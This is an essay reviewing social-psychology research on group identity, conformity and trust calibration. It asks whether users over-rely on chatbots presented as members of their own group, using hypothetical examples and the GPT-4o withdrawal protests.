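# Group Identity and Over-Reliance on Chatbots

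## Group membership, trust and reliance

Since the early 1970s, social psychologists have found that people favour members of their own groups and are often more open to influence from them than from outsiders. Chatbots now appear under team names and national brands, write in regional dialects and take political sides, so users could favour them in the same way. Research on group identity and on how people come to trust and rely on automated systems bears on whether users who see an assistant as one of their own follow it even when it is wrong.

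Suppose Claire and Daniel, both Canadian, each ask a chatbot whether a price that rises by 20 percent and then falls by 20 percent ends up where it started. Both get the same wrong answer, yes, from the same model. (A $100 item would rise to $120 and then fall to $96.) Claire's assistant has a maple leaf next to its name and an opening line about being Canadian too. Each of these is a shared-group label, which is any cue that presents the chatbot as belonging to the user's group. Daniel's assistant has no such label, and experimenters call this version a neutral control. Claire accepts the answer, while Daniel does the calculation and rejects it.

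A maple leaf has no bearing on percentages, so Claire had no good reason to be swayed by it, if she was. Comparing her with Daniel cannot show whether she was, because Daniel may be better at arithmetic. The claim is that among many users who differ only in the label they see, those who see the shared-group label should accept more wrong answers on average. Experiments that did not involve computers give reason to expect this.

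### The minimal group experiments

In the 1960s, a leading account held that groups become hostile when their interests conflict. It came from the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, who had set boys at holiday camps against each other in contests that only one side could win. Henri Tajfel, at the University of Bristol, wanted to see how groups would treat each other without a conflict of interest.

He and his colleagues asked boys of 14 and 15 to guess how many dots they saw on a screen, or to choose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. They then told each boy privately which group he belonged to: the overestimators or the underestimators, the Klee group or the Kandinsky group. The experimenters had assigned the groups at random, though the boys thought the grouping reflected their answers. Each boy then worked alone through a booklet of choices about how to split money between two other boys.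 He knew them only by code number and group, and he could never award money to himself. Some options were fair, some paid out the most money in total, some paid the most to his own group (the ingroup), and some created the largest gap between his group and the other one (the outgroup).

The boys favoured their own group. Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971), in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, found that the largest joint payout had no significant effect on how they divided the money, while profit for the ingroup did. The gap between the groups had the clearest effect. In a made-up example, a boy might pass over a choice that paid his own group 12 and the other group 11 for one that paid 9 and 4. His group would get 3 less, but its lead would grow from 1 to 5. The bias had limits, because fairness also had a real influence on the choices, as Tajfel and Turner (1979) reported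 in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*.

Critics raised two early objections. The first was that boys who like Klee might favour other Klee lovers because they share a taste, without feeling that they belong to a group. In 1973, Billig and Tajfel told participants outright that the assignment was random, and they found the same favouritism. Gerard and Hoyt raised the second objection, that talk of "groups" hinted to the boys what the experimenters wanted to see. Tajfel and Turner replied that few participants could guess the hypothesis afterwards, and that not all of those few acted on it. They added that if a hint is enough to set off competition, and not cooperation or an even split, someone still has to explain why competition comes so easily. Their reply is fair, but it leaves open how much of the effect is a learned norm about how groups behave. The same doubt applies to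 any experiment in which people are given a label and their response to it is measured.

The minimal group effect has held up reasonably well, though its size varies widely. *Minimal Group Effect*, a textbook chapter by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, draws on a meta-analysis by Pechar and Kranton that covers more than four decades of these studies. Bias grew most reliably when experimenters made the group identity more prominent, for instance by giving members a sense of common fate. It also grew when they primed norms of loyalty or competition, and shrank when they stressed equality. Most participants were middle-class university students in the Global North. Rahal and Spuntrup (2025) sampled more widely in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, using a colour perception task to sort 1,850 people into groups. Favouritism varied substantially between cultures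 and was linked to greater uncertainty in the society. Their groups were not quite minimal, since participants also went through a stage meant to reinforce membership.

The main limit of this work for the question about chatbots is that the boys handed out money and were never asked whether a statement was true. People may favour someone in a payout without believing what that person says. However, the 540 adults in *Copy the In-group*, an online social-learning experiment with minimal groups, copied ingroup members even over players they perceived as more reliable.

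### Social identity theory and self-categorization theory

Tajfel and his student John Turner built social identity theory to explain these results. They defined social identity as the part of a person's self-image that comes from the groups they see themselves as belonging to. People want to think well of themselves, so they want their groups to compare well with others, a motive known as positive distinctiveness. The booklets let the boys compare the groups only by money, so they used it to put their own group ahead, which would explain why they gave up profit for a wider gap. According to Tajfel and Turner, the effect requires that the person has made the membership part of their self-concept, that the situation allows a comparison on something that matters, and that the outgroup is worth comparing with.

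Jetten (2025), in the encyclopedia entry *Social Identity*, reports that researchers have largely abandoned this account's hypothesis that a favourable comparison between groups raises a member's self-esteem, for lack of evidence. Favouritism also does not follow in any simple way from identification, which is how strongly a person feels that a group membership is part of who they are. Competitive settings increase bias and cooperative ones reduce it. So a questionnaire measuring how strongly Claire identifies as Canadian would not, on its own, predict how she treats a Canadian assistant.

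After Tajfel died in 1982, Turner and other colleagues developed the cognitive side of social identity theory into a separate theory, self-categorization theory, which they published in 1987. In *Social Identity Theory and Self-categorization Theory*, Hornsey (2008) describes how the two differ. Social identity theory is mainly about relations between groups and explains rivalry and favouritism by a motive. Self-categorization theory is about when people think of themselves as group members and what changes once they do, including whom they listen to inside the group.

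Turner and his colleagues described the self at three levels. A person can think of themselves as a human being, as a member of some group of humans, or as an individual unlike other individuals. The more they think of themselves at one level, the less they do so at the others. A category is salient when a person is using it, and salience depends on accessibility and fit.

Accessibility is how readily a category comes to mind. Something in the situation may prime it briefly, as a hockey final might prime "Canadian", or it may be always near the surface because the person uses it often. Fit is how well the category matches what the person sees, and it has a comparative and a normative side. Comparative fit is high when the differences between categories look large next to the differences within them. Researchers express this as the meta-contrast ratio:

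meta-contrast ratio = average perceived difference between categories ÷ average perceived difference within a category

Suppose Claire sees the Canadians and Americans in a discussion as six points apart on some scale. If she sees the Canadians as two points apart from each other, the ratio is three, and nationality is a sensible way to group the people in the discussion. If she sees the Canadians as six points apart from each other too, the ratio falls to one, and nationality is no longer a useful way to group them. Normative fit is high when people behave in line with the stereotype of their group. An assistant with a maple leaf that wrote prices in Canadian dollars would have higher normative fit than one that kept quoting American sales tax.

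Salience is therefore different from identification. Claire may care a great deal about being Canadian without thinking about it while she works out a discount. A group label should have little effect when nobody is thinking about it, and a chat between one user and one assistant offers little comparative fit because no outgroup is present.

Once a category is salient, people undergo what Turner and his colleagues called depersonalization, a term that has a different meaning in psychiatry. They come to see themselves and other members less as individuals and more as interchangeable examples of the group's prototype, their working idea of what defines the group. The prototype shifts with the context and includes the attitudes and conduct expected of members. Hornsey explains that, on this view, members look to the group's norms to learn what to think, and expect to agree with one another.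 The members closest to the prototype have the most influence.

This is why self-categorization theory is more useful for explaining why people accept wrong answers from chatbots. Positive distinctiveness might lead Claire to speak well of a Canadian assistant or rate it above an American one. Depersonalization would give her a reason to take its answer as her own, if she counts it as a member of her group.

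The names are easy to confuse. Seaborn (2025) calls Turner's theory "social categorization theory" in *Social Identity in Human-Agent Interaction*, a primer that applies both theories to robots and chatbots. In most writing, that phrase means self-categorization theory. "Social categorization" on its own means sorting people, including oneself, into groups, and both theories depend on it.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

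Research on automation distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. A person trusts a source when they are willing to depend on it even though its errors could harm them, and relies on it when they let its advice determine their answer or action. The distinction comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of work on autopilots, industrial controllers and similar systems. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Other researchers had defined it as an intention, or even as the act of relying, but Lee and See objected that this confuses the effect of trust with the effects of everything else that shapes behaviour.

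They treat trust as an attitude that forms from beliefs about a system and leads to an intention to use it. People act on that intention if circumstances allow, which they often do not. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own ability also affect reliance, so trust guides it without fully determining it. Daniel might trust his chatbot as much as Claire trusts hers and still reject its answer because he has done the sum himself and is sure of his result.

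Over-reliance is following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. Lee and See use the broader terms misuse and disuse. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

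Calibrated trust rises and falls with the accuracy of the source. Lee and See call trust that exceeds what a system can do overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They also describe resolution, which is how much a user's trust differs between better and worse systems. A user with poor resolution trusts a model that is right half the time nearly as much as one that is right nine times in ten. Another property, specificity, is whether trust is tied to particular functions, so that a user might trust an assistant to summarize a letter but doubt its percentages. A group label covers everything the assistant does and stays the same whether the model behind it is good or bad. If labels do raise trust, they would probably not improve resolution or specificity, and might harm both.

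### The claim in four premises

With these terms the claim about Claire breaks into four steps:

1. Users categorize the assistant as a fellow member of their group.
2. This raises their trust in it beyond what its accuracy warrants.
3. The added trust makes them follow its advice more.
4. The added following includes wrong advice that they would otherwise have rejected.

Each step can fail even if the ones before it hold. Claire may notice the maple leaf and take it for branding, in which case premise 1 is false and the rest of the argument does not apply. Self-categorization theory gives some reason to expect this. The most inclusive level of the self that Turner and his colleagues described is "human being", which excludes a chatbot, and Seaborn suggests that "artificial agent" may be a broad category of its own. Because the levels of the self compete, a user who is thinking about the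 contrast between people and machines is not thinking much about Canadians and Americans at that moment.

Premise 2 requires more than a rise in trust. Suppose the model is right 90 percent of the time, but Claire has been treating it as if it were right 60 percent of the time. The maple leaf label raises her estimate to 75 percent. She has no good reason for the change, because the label doesn't indicate accuracy, but her estimate is now closer to the model's actual accuracy. She would overtrust the model only if her estimate rose above 90 percent. A study that reports higher trust without comparing it with accuracy has therefore tested only half of the premise. Even at 75 percent, however, Claire may accept some wrong answers that she would have caught at 60 percent, so over-reliance can grow among people who still trust the model too little.

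Premise 3 is in doubt because people's attitudes do not always match their behaviour. A user may rate the assistant with the familiar flag as more trustworthy on a questionnaire, yet give the same answer she would have given anyway, because she is confident in her own sum or because checking takes her no effort.

Premise 4 contains the practical worry, and testing it requires separate counts of the right and wrong answers that users follow, not just a single figure for how often they follow the advice. Suppose the model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and users of the unlabelled assistant follow 60 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones. If users with the shared-group label follow 70 and 8, the label has increased reliance and done no harm. If they follow 70 and 13, it has added five cases of over-reliance and removed ten of under-reliance, and whether that is better overall depends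 on how much harm a wrong answer does. The premise also covers only wrong answers that users "would otherwise have rejected". If Claire already believed that the price ends up where it started, the assistant only confirmed her mistake. Nobody can observe her both with and without the maple leaf on the same question, so the evidence has to come from comparing groups of users like her and Daniel.

Labelled users might also accept more wrong answers for a reason that has little to do with the theory. Claire could take the maple leaf to mean that the assistant knows Canadian shops and prices, and defer to it as she would to any local expert, without thinking of it as a member of her group.

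## Why people believe members of their own group

Turner argued that people do more than defer to local experts. They treat a fellow group member's view as evidence because they see that member as like themselves. He was disputing a 1955 paper in which Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two kinds of influence. In informational influence, a person takes what others say as evidence about the world. In normative influence, a person goes along with others to win approval or avoid disapproval. Informational influence changes what people believe, while normative influence may change only what they say in front of others.

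On that view, groups influenced their members mostly through pressure. Turner argued that a group can also change what its members privately believe, because they trust it to be right. He called this referent informational influence, as Spears (2021) explains in *Social Influence and Group Identity*, a review of the research.

### How disagreement changes beliefs

In Turner's account, people expect that others who look at the same thing with the same abilities will see what they see. If Claire thinks someone is like her in the ways that matter for a question, she expects that person to reach the same answer she did. If they do, she becomes more confident, because her answer now seems to reflect the world and not some quirk of her own.

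When a person disagrees with someone she considers similar to herself, she becomes uncertain, because at least one of them has made a mistake and it could be her. She might check again, decide that they were answering different questions, or decide that the other person is not like her after all. If none of these removes the doubt, she has a reason to move towards the other person's answer and to believe it. Disagreement with someone she considers different troubles her less, because the difference between them explains it.

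The group that matters depends on the question. Spears suggests it might be everyone with normal eyesight when people judge the length of a line, and a small circle of like-minded people when they form a political opinion. He describes a 2007 experiment by Lea and colleagues in which each discussion group had a British man, a British woman, a Dutch man and a Dutch woman. Opinions moved apart by nationality, but not by sex, when the groups discussed whether British food is bad, and by sex, but not by nationality, when they discussed whether television should show more sport.

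This is a problem for the claim about Claire. Being Canadian might affect whose opinion she trusts about tipping or hockey, but for a question about percentages, the relevant group is people who can calculate them.

### Group membership in Asch's line task

A 1990 experiment also tested a group membership that was irrelevant to the question. It used a task Solomon Asch devised in the 1950s, in which a participant hears several other people say which of three lines matches a fourth, then gives an answer. The others work for the experimenter, and on some trials they all give the same wrong answer. People who did the task alone made mistakes less than 1 percent of the time, but 76 percent of Asch's participants went along with a wrong majority at least once.

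Jetten and Hornsey (2014) point out in *The line between conformity and resistance* that participants still dissented about twice as often as they conformed. Many of those who conformed said afterwards that they had thought the majority was wrong but had not wanted to look foolish, which is normative influence. Others had concluded that their own eyes were deceiving them. Only this second group had changed what they believed, and that change is what Turner was trying to explain.

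In *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are*, Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues (1990) had the experimenter introduce three confederates to participants either as fellow psychology students or as students of ancient history. The participants were 50 psychology students, according to *Abrams et al. (1990)*, a set of student flashcards on Knowt. The confederates gave wrong answers on 9 of 18 trials. Some participants answered aloud, while others wrote their answers privately, under the pretext of keeping the score sheet while the experimenter ran the computer. Group membership gave participants no good reason to trust one set of confederates more than the other, because studying psychology does not improve eyesight.

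Participants who answered aloud conformed on an average of 5.23 of the nine trials with the ingroup and 0.75 with the outgroup, according to Knowt's *asch*, another set of student notes. These averages are 58 percent and 8 percent. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, a paper on conformity among language models, quote the same two figures and add an "identity-neutral baseline" of 32 percent. However, the design in the flashcards has no neutral condition, and the 32 percent there is the rate across all participants. If the four conditions were about the same size, the rates for private answers can be worked out roughly:

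(58 + 8 + private ingroup + private outgroup) ÷ 4 = 32

The two private rates must add up to 62, so they average 31 percent, and according to the flashcards they did not differ significantly. The 50-point gap therefore appeared when participants answered in front of the confederates, and little or none of it remained when they answered privately. With about a dozen people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest private difference.

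Claire's situation is closer to the private condition, because she reads the chatbot's answer with no other Canadians watching. The 58 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often she would accept the chatbot's mistakes. But participants also reported more uncertainty after hearing ingroup confederates than outgroup ones, as Turner's account predicts. Abrams and colleagues also argue that people feel normative pressure mainly from those they consider members of their own group.

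In another of their experiments, participants in a dark room watched a still point of light, which appears to move. People who estimate the movement together tend to converge on a shared answer. The more obviously the confederates belonged to a different category, the less they influenced that answer. The participants had little visual evidence to judge by, like a user who asks a chatbot something she has no way of working out. Group membership is more likely to affect belief on such questions than on a discount that Claire could calculate herself.

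The wider evidence suggests a much smaller effect than the difference between 58 and 8 percent. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined 133 experiments that used Asch's task. In the 97 from the United States, an outgroup majority reduced conformity by about a fifth of a standard deviation, after allowing for other differences between the experiments. For comparison, the average effect of facing a wrong majority was about nine tenths of a standard deviation. The reduction was not statistically significant in the full set of 133, of which only 12 used an outgroup majority.

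Bond and Smith also note that the usual majority of unfamiliar fellow students probably already counts as an ingroup, so an ordinary Asch experiment cannot provide the missing neutral baseline either. They found no significant difference in conformity between experiments where the majority could learn the participant's answers and those where it could not, so their results do not show that people conform only for the sake of appearances. However, only 14 experiments kept the answers from the majority.

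### Acceptance or closer reading

If a shared label makes Claire give an assistant's view more weight, she might accept the answer without reading the explanation, or she might think the explanation deserves a careful reading.

More trust in an assistant could either increase or reduce over-reliance, depending on whether it leads users to read fewer or more of the explanations. Suppose an assistant gives 20 wrong answers, and the explanations for 12 of them contain a mistake that a careful reader would catch. A user who reads half of the explanations and accepts the rest unread catches 6 mistakes and accepts 14 wrong answers. If a group label leads her to read every explanation, she accepts 8 wrong answers. If it leads her to read none, she accepts all 20.

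Spears cites a 1990 study of persuasive messages by Mackie, Worth and Asuncion among early studies in which ingroup sources tended to be more influential than outgroup sources and also led people to process the information more thoroughly. So people who are more open to ingroup messages are not necessarily less critical of them. Researchers can distinguish openness from uncritical acceptance by varying the quality of the argument, since people who accept a message because of its source should find weak arguments about as persuasive as strong ones.

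Reading a chatbot's answer more closely helps only if the mistake is visible. If an assistant explained its answer to Claire by writing "$120 minus 20 percent is $100", she would have a fair chance of catching the error. But an invented court case can look just like a real one, and she could study the explanation for a long time without learning that the case does not exist.

Seaborn reports only weak correlations between how strongly people identify with a group and how much they favour it, but Spears treats identification as perhaps the main factor in whether people conform to a group's norms. He cites a 2009 study by White and colleagues in which group norms predicted recycling among people who identified strongly with the group.

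These findings are compatible, because a person can follow her group's norms without rating it above other groups. But neither outcome is quite what matters here, since a recycling norm concerns what members should do and Claire's question has a correct answer. If strongly identified Canadians did not rate a Canadian assistant more highly, that would be weak evidence against Turner. It would be stronger evidence against him if they were no more likely than other Canadians to follow its advice.

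### Expecting favourable treatment

People might also trust members of their own group because they expect kindness from them, whether or not those members see the world as they do. *Group-based trust in strangers* (Foddy, Platow and Yamagishi, 2009) tested this by asking participants to choose which of two strangers would decide their payment. Both strangers had the same sum to divide as they liked, but only one came from the participant's own university or major.

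Most participants preferred the ingroup stranger, even when the stereotype of their own group was less positive than that of the other group, so they were not simply choosing the group they thought had nicer people. Foddy and colleagues then had participants choose between strangers who did not know which group the participant belonged to, and the preference disappeared. The ingroup stranger was just as similar to the participant as before, but could not know that the participant was a fellow member to favour. *Two experimental tests of trust in in-group strangers*, by Platow, Foddy and other colleagues, examines the role of common knowledge, where both sides know that they share a group and know that the other knows it too.

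People have a practical reason to expect such favours from members of their own group. *Category-Based Learning About Deviant Outgroup Members Hinders Performance in Trust Decision Making* (Telga, de Lemus and colleagues, 2018) describes a theory in which people who cooperate within their group gain a reputation as reliable, which helps them remain part of it. Someone who cheats a fellow member puts that reputation at risk. A chatbot has no place in the group to lose, so its users don't have this reason to expect special treatment from it.

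The two accounts therefore predict different results for a chatbot with a shared-group label:

| Situation | If users expect agreement | If users expect favourable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant does not know the user's group | The label can still increase reliance | The label has no effect |
| The question is factual and nobody gains from a wrong answer | The label increases reliance if the group seems relevant | The label has little effect |
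| The assistant could favour some people over others, as when it allocates refunds | The label matters only if users think the group shares a view on the question | The label increases reliance if users expect a favour |
| Users keep in mind that the assistant has no reputation in the group | The label still works if they see the assistant as similar | The effect disappears |

The predictions about favourable treatment assume that users think about what a chatbot has to gain or lose. Users might instead respond to the label out of a habit formed with people, or expect the company behind a Canadian assistant to look after its Canadian customers. In either case, the label could affect them even though the chatbot itself has no reputation to protect.

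Turner's account can extend beyond human group members. Spears imagines someone alone in an unfamiliar forest who sees a rabbit bolt from something out of sight. The person has good reason to be wary, because tigers prey on both humans and rabbits. This shared danger makes the rabbit's reaction informative, even though the rabbit owes the person nothing and has no reputation with them. A chatbot that introduces itself as Canadian has not shown that it shares anything relevant with Claire, so she would have to infer the similarity from the label alone.

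Turner's account gives more reason than the money experiments to expect Claire to accept a wrong answer about percentages, since getting a sum right isn't a favour to her. The money experiments apply better to questions on which an adviser might take sides, such as which of two shops she should buy from.

### Warranted and unwarranted premiums

It can be rational to trust one's own group more. The extra trust is warranted if it matches a real difference in accuracy. Suppose Daniel is a pharmacist, and on questions about drugs his colleagues are right 80 percent of the time and people outside the field 70 percent. If he trusts each group according to its record, he trusts his colleagues 10 points more, and all of that extra trust is warranted. If he instead treats his colleagues as right 90 percent of the time, he trusts them 20 points more, and only half of the extra trust is warranted.

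Trusting members of one's own group more than outsiders still leads to mistakes, even when the extra trust is justified. Suppose Daniel's colleague answers 80 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, an outsider answers 70 percent correctly, and their errors are independent. Only the colleague is right in 24 percent of cases (0.8 × 0.3), and only the outsider is right in 14 percent (0.2 × 0.7). When they disagree, the colleague is therefore right 63 percent of the time (24 out of 38). Daniel should side with his colleague, but he will be wrong in more than a third of these disagreements.

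Counting only the wrong answers a person accepts can make him look far more biased towards his own group than he is. Suppose Daniel is right 75 percent of the time on his own, his colleagues are right 80 percent of the time, and outsiders are right less often than he is. If he cannot tell which pieces of advice are good, he gets the best score by always following colleagues and never following outsiders. Over 100 questions with advice from each group, he would accept 20 wrong answers from colleagues and none from outsiders. That looks like strong ingroup bias, but any other policy would lower his score.

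Spears similarly calls it rational to defer to a group's expertise where that expertise is relevant to the topic. A Canadian assistant trained on Canadian tax law would deserve extra trust about Canadian taxes, but not about percentages. If two assistants run on the same model and differ only in their label, neither deserves extra trust on any question. Favouring the ingroup is an error only when membership does not predict accuracy, or when the extra trust is larger than the difference in accuracy.

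What group membership predicts also depends on what a person already knows about the source. Telga and colleagues studied this by having white women at a Spanish university play a repeated trust game. In each round, the player could keep €1 or pass it to a partner whose photograph she saw. If she passed it, the partner received €5 and either kept it all or returned €2.50. Passing the euro earns more on average than keeping it if the partner returns money more than 40 percent of the time.

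The partners came from the player's ingroup or an outgroup, defined by gender in one experiment and by ethnicity in others. In one group, three of the four partners returned money 75 percent of the time and the fourth only 25 percent. In the other group, three returned it 25 percent of the time and the fourth 75 percent. On average, members of the first group returned money 62.5 percent of the time and members of the second 37.5 percent. Group membership was therefore useful for predicting how a stranger would behave, but misleading about the one member of each group who behaved differently.

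Players learned to judge partners in both groups as individuals, but they adjusted less well to the unusual partner in the outgroup. This difference was significant for gender (p = 0.04) but fell short of the usual 0.05 threshold in the first two experiments on ethnicity (p = 0.09 and p = 0.058). An earlier study that Telga and colleagues partly repeated found the opposite pattern, so the evidence is modest.

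The players did not always start out trusting their own group more, either. Women initially cooperated with women 68 percent of the time and with men 61 percent of the time. But white players cooperated more with black partners (70 percent) than with white ones (60 percent), and Telga and colleagues found a similar result when they repeated the experiment with both a black and a white experimenter. In the first experiments, these initial preferences disappeared by the time players met a new set of partners halfway through.

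If the same pattern held for chatbots, users who got regular feedback might recognize an unreliable ingroup assistant fairly quickly, but take longer to notice that an outgroup assistant was unusually good. However, players in the trust game saw the result of every round, while chatbot users often never learn whether an answer was right. Without that feedback, Claire may keep relying on the label long after the assistant's record would have been a better guide. If she checked 50 answers to similar questions from a Canadian assistant and 50 from an unlabelled one, and each got 35 right, the maple leaf would give her no reason to trust the Canadian one more.

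## What counts as seeing a chatbot as a group member

On Turner's account, Claire gives extra weight to the assistant's answer only if she counts it as a fellow Canadian. She could notice the maple leaf, or even like it, without seeing the assistant that way.

A user sees a chatbot as a fellow group member when she thinks of herself as belonging to a group, places the chatbot in the same group, and bases what she expects of it on that shared membership. All three conditions must hold at once. Someone who isn't thinking of herself as Canadian can recognize a "Canadian assistant" without feeling that they have anything in common. A proud Canadian might see the assistant's maple leaf as just branding. Another user might jokingly call the assistant "one of us" but judge its arithmetic as she would a calculator's.

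*A Social Identity Theory of Leadership* (Hogg, 2001) contrasts social identity with personal identity, which comes from a person's unique qualities and their relationships with particular people.

The contrast suggests a rough test. People who think in terms of groups treat members of a group as more or less interchangeable. If Claire's extra trust comes from shared membership, some of it should carry over to a different assistant with the same maple leaf, and it should fade if her own assistant loses the leaf. If her extra trust stays with one assistant regardless of its label, something else probably explains it.

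### Similarity, liking and closeness

A chatbot can resemble a user in ways unrelated to any group, for instance by sharing her dry humour. In *Prototypical similarity, self-categorization, and depersonalized attraction*, Hogg, Hardie and Reynolds (1995) separated this kind of resemblance from resemblance on traits typical of a group. They asked 219 people to rate someone they expected to work with, either as a partner or as a fellow member of a group called "Visual" or "Tactile". This person was either similar to or different from the participant on each of two dimensions, one more typical of the Visual group and the other more typical of the Tactile group.

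Participants preferred fellow group members to ordinary partners when those members resembled them on the dimension typical of the group, and rated members lower when they differed on it. How similar the person seemed overall did not explain these effects. A group label could therefore make users harsher. If Claire thinks of her assistant as Canadian, she may mind more when it writes "color" instead of "colour".

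Liking also comes in two forms. Hogg uses "social attraction" for liking someone because they fit the group's prototype, and "personal attraction" for liking someone for their own qualities or because of a personal relationship. Daniel could find a fellow pharmacist tiresome and still trust her as a pharmacist. A questionnaire that asks only how much users like an assistant would not distinguish between them.

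Anthropomorphism, or attributing human traits to a machine, is also different from seeing it as a group member. Curșeu and Radu (2026), in *Beyond the Machine*, argue that cues such as a name, a voice or a face lead people to categorize an AI system socially, much as they would a person. Their paper proposes this theory but does not test it. Even if they are right, people could place the system in either the ingroup or an outgroup, just as hockey fans see a rival team's supporters as human but still as an outgroup.

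Users can also feel close to a chatbot without seeing human traits in it, or see human traits in it without feeling close, so researchers measure the two separately. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) asked users of AI companions to choose one of seven pairs of overlapping circles to show how much they overlapped with the companion. A separate 11-item scale measured the extent to which they thought the companion could have experiences. Neither measure mentions a group.

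Some people go further and treat a chatbot's output as part of themselves. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on people and computers, uses the same circles to describe how far people take AI into their understanding of who they are. At one end, people treat AI as a separate tool, while further along, teenagers adopt AI-written college essays as their own. A student who does this may accept the chatbot's mistakes, even without seeing it as a member of her group, because she no longer thinks of them as someone else's claims.

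This is the hardest of the neighbouring ideas to separate from membership, because self-categorization also brings other people closer to the self. Hogg writes that people may come to see fellow members as extensions of themselves. But that closeness depends on the group and applies to its other members, while the student's closeness to her chatbot does neither.

### Five hard cases

An employee sees her employer's in-house assistant as a fellow group member if she thinks of herself as one of the staff and treats the assistant as a colleague. Belonging to the company isn't enough, since office equipment does too. She may also trust the assistant for reasons unrelated to group membership, such as trusting it about travel expenses because it can search the travel policy, which is a good reason. Her view of the assistant could change quickly. When the company competes with another firm, she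 might count the assistant as part of "we". During a pay dispute, she may sort people into workers and managers, and the assistant could look like something the managers bought.

A bot that writes in the user's dialect is harder to classify. Among people, dialect is fairly good evidence of where someone grew up, but a chatbot did not grow up anywhere and can change dialect on request. Seaborn uses the term identity passing for cases where people treat an agent as a group member because it resembles one closely enough, even though it does not meet all the criteria. In identity rejection, people do not accept the cue as a sign of membership. One of Seaborn's examples is a 2023 study by Cumbal and colleagues, in which Swedish participants rated a robot with a Swedish accent as less competent than robots with other accents. A dialect can also make a bot more pleasant to read without making it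 seem like a group member, which complicates any experiment on dialect.

A political party's chatbot is more likely to be seen as a group member, because party politics supplies an obvious outgroup. But a supporter may see it only as a channel for the party's press office. She would then have good reason to trust it on what the party proposes, but much less on whether the proposal would work. If she accepts its forecast because it is "on our side", she is treating it as a group member.

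A companion chatbot that a user loves usually falls outside the definition. The user values that particular chatbot and their history together, which counts as personal identity under Hogg's distinction. The user may trust it far too much, but a theory of group influence would not explain why. The exception would be a user who sees the two of them as a small group with its own ways of doing things in a hostile world.

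The last case is a loyal user of one company's model who scorns a rival's. This looks like a clear example of positive distinctiveness, the motive to see one's own group compare well with others. But the group may consist of the people who use the model, and the model could be their emblem, like a flag, rather than a fellow member. Such a user might still defend the model's wrong answers, because admitting them would embarrass her side. Group identity would then be causing over-reliance, but this would not support premise 1, which requires her to see the model itself as a member.

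### The protests over GPT-4o

Some of these distinctions were visible when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model that many ChatGPT users had talked to for over a year. The company replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it within days after users protested, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Users campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts over nine days in August 2025. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and about 13 percent described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. Some users had named their chatbot and believed it existed only in that model. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

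These users' feelings fail the test of interchangeability, because they did not transfer their affection to GPT-5, even though it came from the same company and appeared in the same app. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) notes that users called the successors "cold", "robotic" and "soulless", and interprets the protest as grief over a lost attachment. A defender of the group account could reply that GPT-5 was a poor example of whatever group GPT-4o belonged to. That group might be humanity, since the user whose plea gave Lai's paper its title said that only one model "still feels human". But she might equally have been attributing human traits to the model rather than counting it as a member of her group, and the posts don't show which.

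The protesters did form a group of their own. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026 and sorted them with a language model. Of the 57,419 clear enough to classify, about 11 percent were mainly about the campaign itself, such as its petitions. Among the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes, 37 percent cited trust or the relationship, 31 percent cited the model's style or the quality of its responses, and 29 percent cited users' rights or fair treatment.

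Lai's results suggest that attachment to the model and solidarity among users are partly separate. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (27.7 versus 14.9 percent), but they were not significantly more likely to use the language of friendship and grief. One user thanked OpenAI for bringing the model back and added, "We are a family." The user may have been including GPT-4o in the family, or may have meant only the people who missed it.

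Neither Lai nor Wu set out to measure whether users saw the model as a group member, and people who post under a campaign hashtag are unlikely to be typical users. The protests are good evidence that people can become attached to a chatbot, but they offer little support for premise 1.

### Which parts of the theory apply to machines

Seaborn describes social identity between people and machines as largely one-way, at least for now, because people do nearly all of the categorizing. Designers give a chatbot its name and manner, and users decide how to interpret them. The chatbot does not choose a group, value its membership or feel pressure to follow the group's norms.

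The parts of the theory that happen in the user's head transfer most easily to machines. A user can sort a machine into a group, stereotype it, favour it or conform to it without any corresponding process in the machine. Seaborn expects machines with humanlike features to trigger at least some of these responses, because people respond socially to even slight cues. The parts that depend on both sides, such as loyalty or negotiating what the group stands for, are less likely to transfer.

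For the claim about Claire, a one-way process may be enough, since she can think the assistant is like her whether or not it is. The obstacle is that the assistant is also a machine. Seaborn points out that the social identity approach offers little guidance on cases where two parties differ at the most inclusive level, human and non-human, but share a category below it.

A few of the studies Seaborn reviews suggest that being a machine can matter more than a narrower category such as gender. In a 2009 experiment, men and women did not favour a robot whose voice matched their own gender, and the fact that it was a robot explained their reactions better. People may also accept a machine they see as part of an outgroup. Students in their twenties generally perceived an AI instructor as an older adult, but the older students among them still tended to find it credible, perhaps because an older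 instructor matched their idea of a mentor.

Seaborn presents these principles as axioms and illustrates them with selected studies. According to one, humanlike agents will trigger social identity processes. According to others, people may not respond as expected, and not every identity will matter every time. Together, the principles are compatible with almost any result. They can help researchers decide what to test, but they cannot show that a maple leaf makes Claire see her assistant as Canadian.

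### Chatbots as an outgroup

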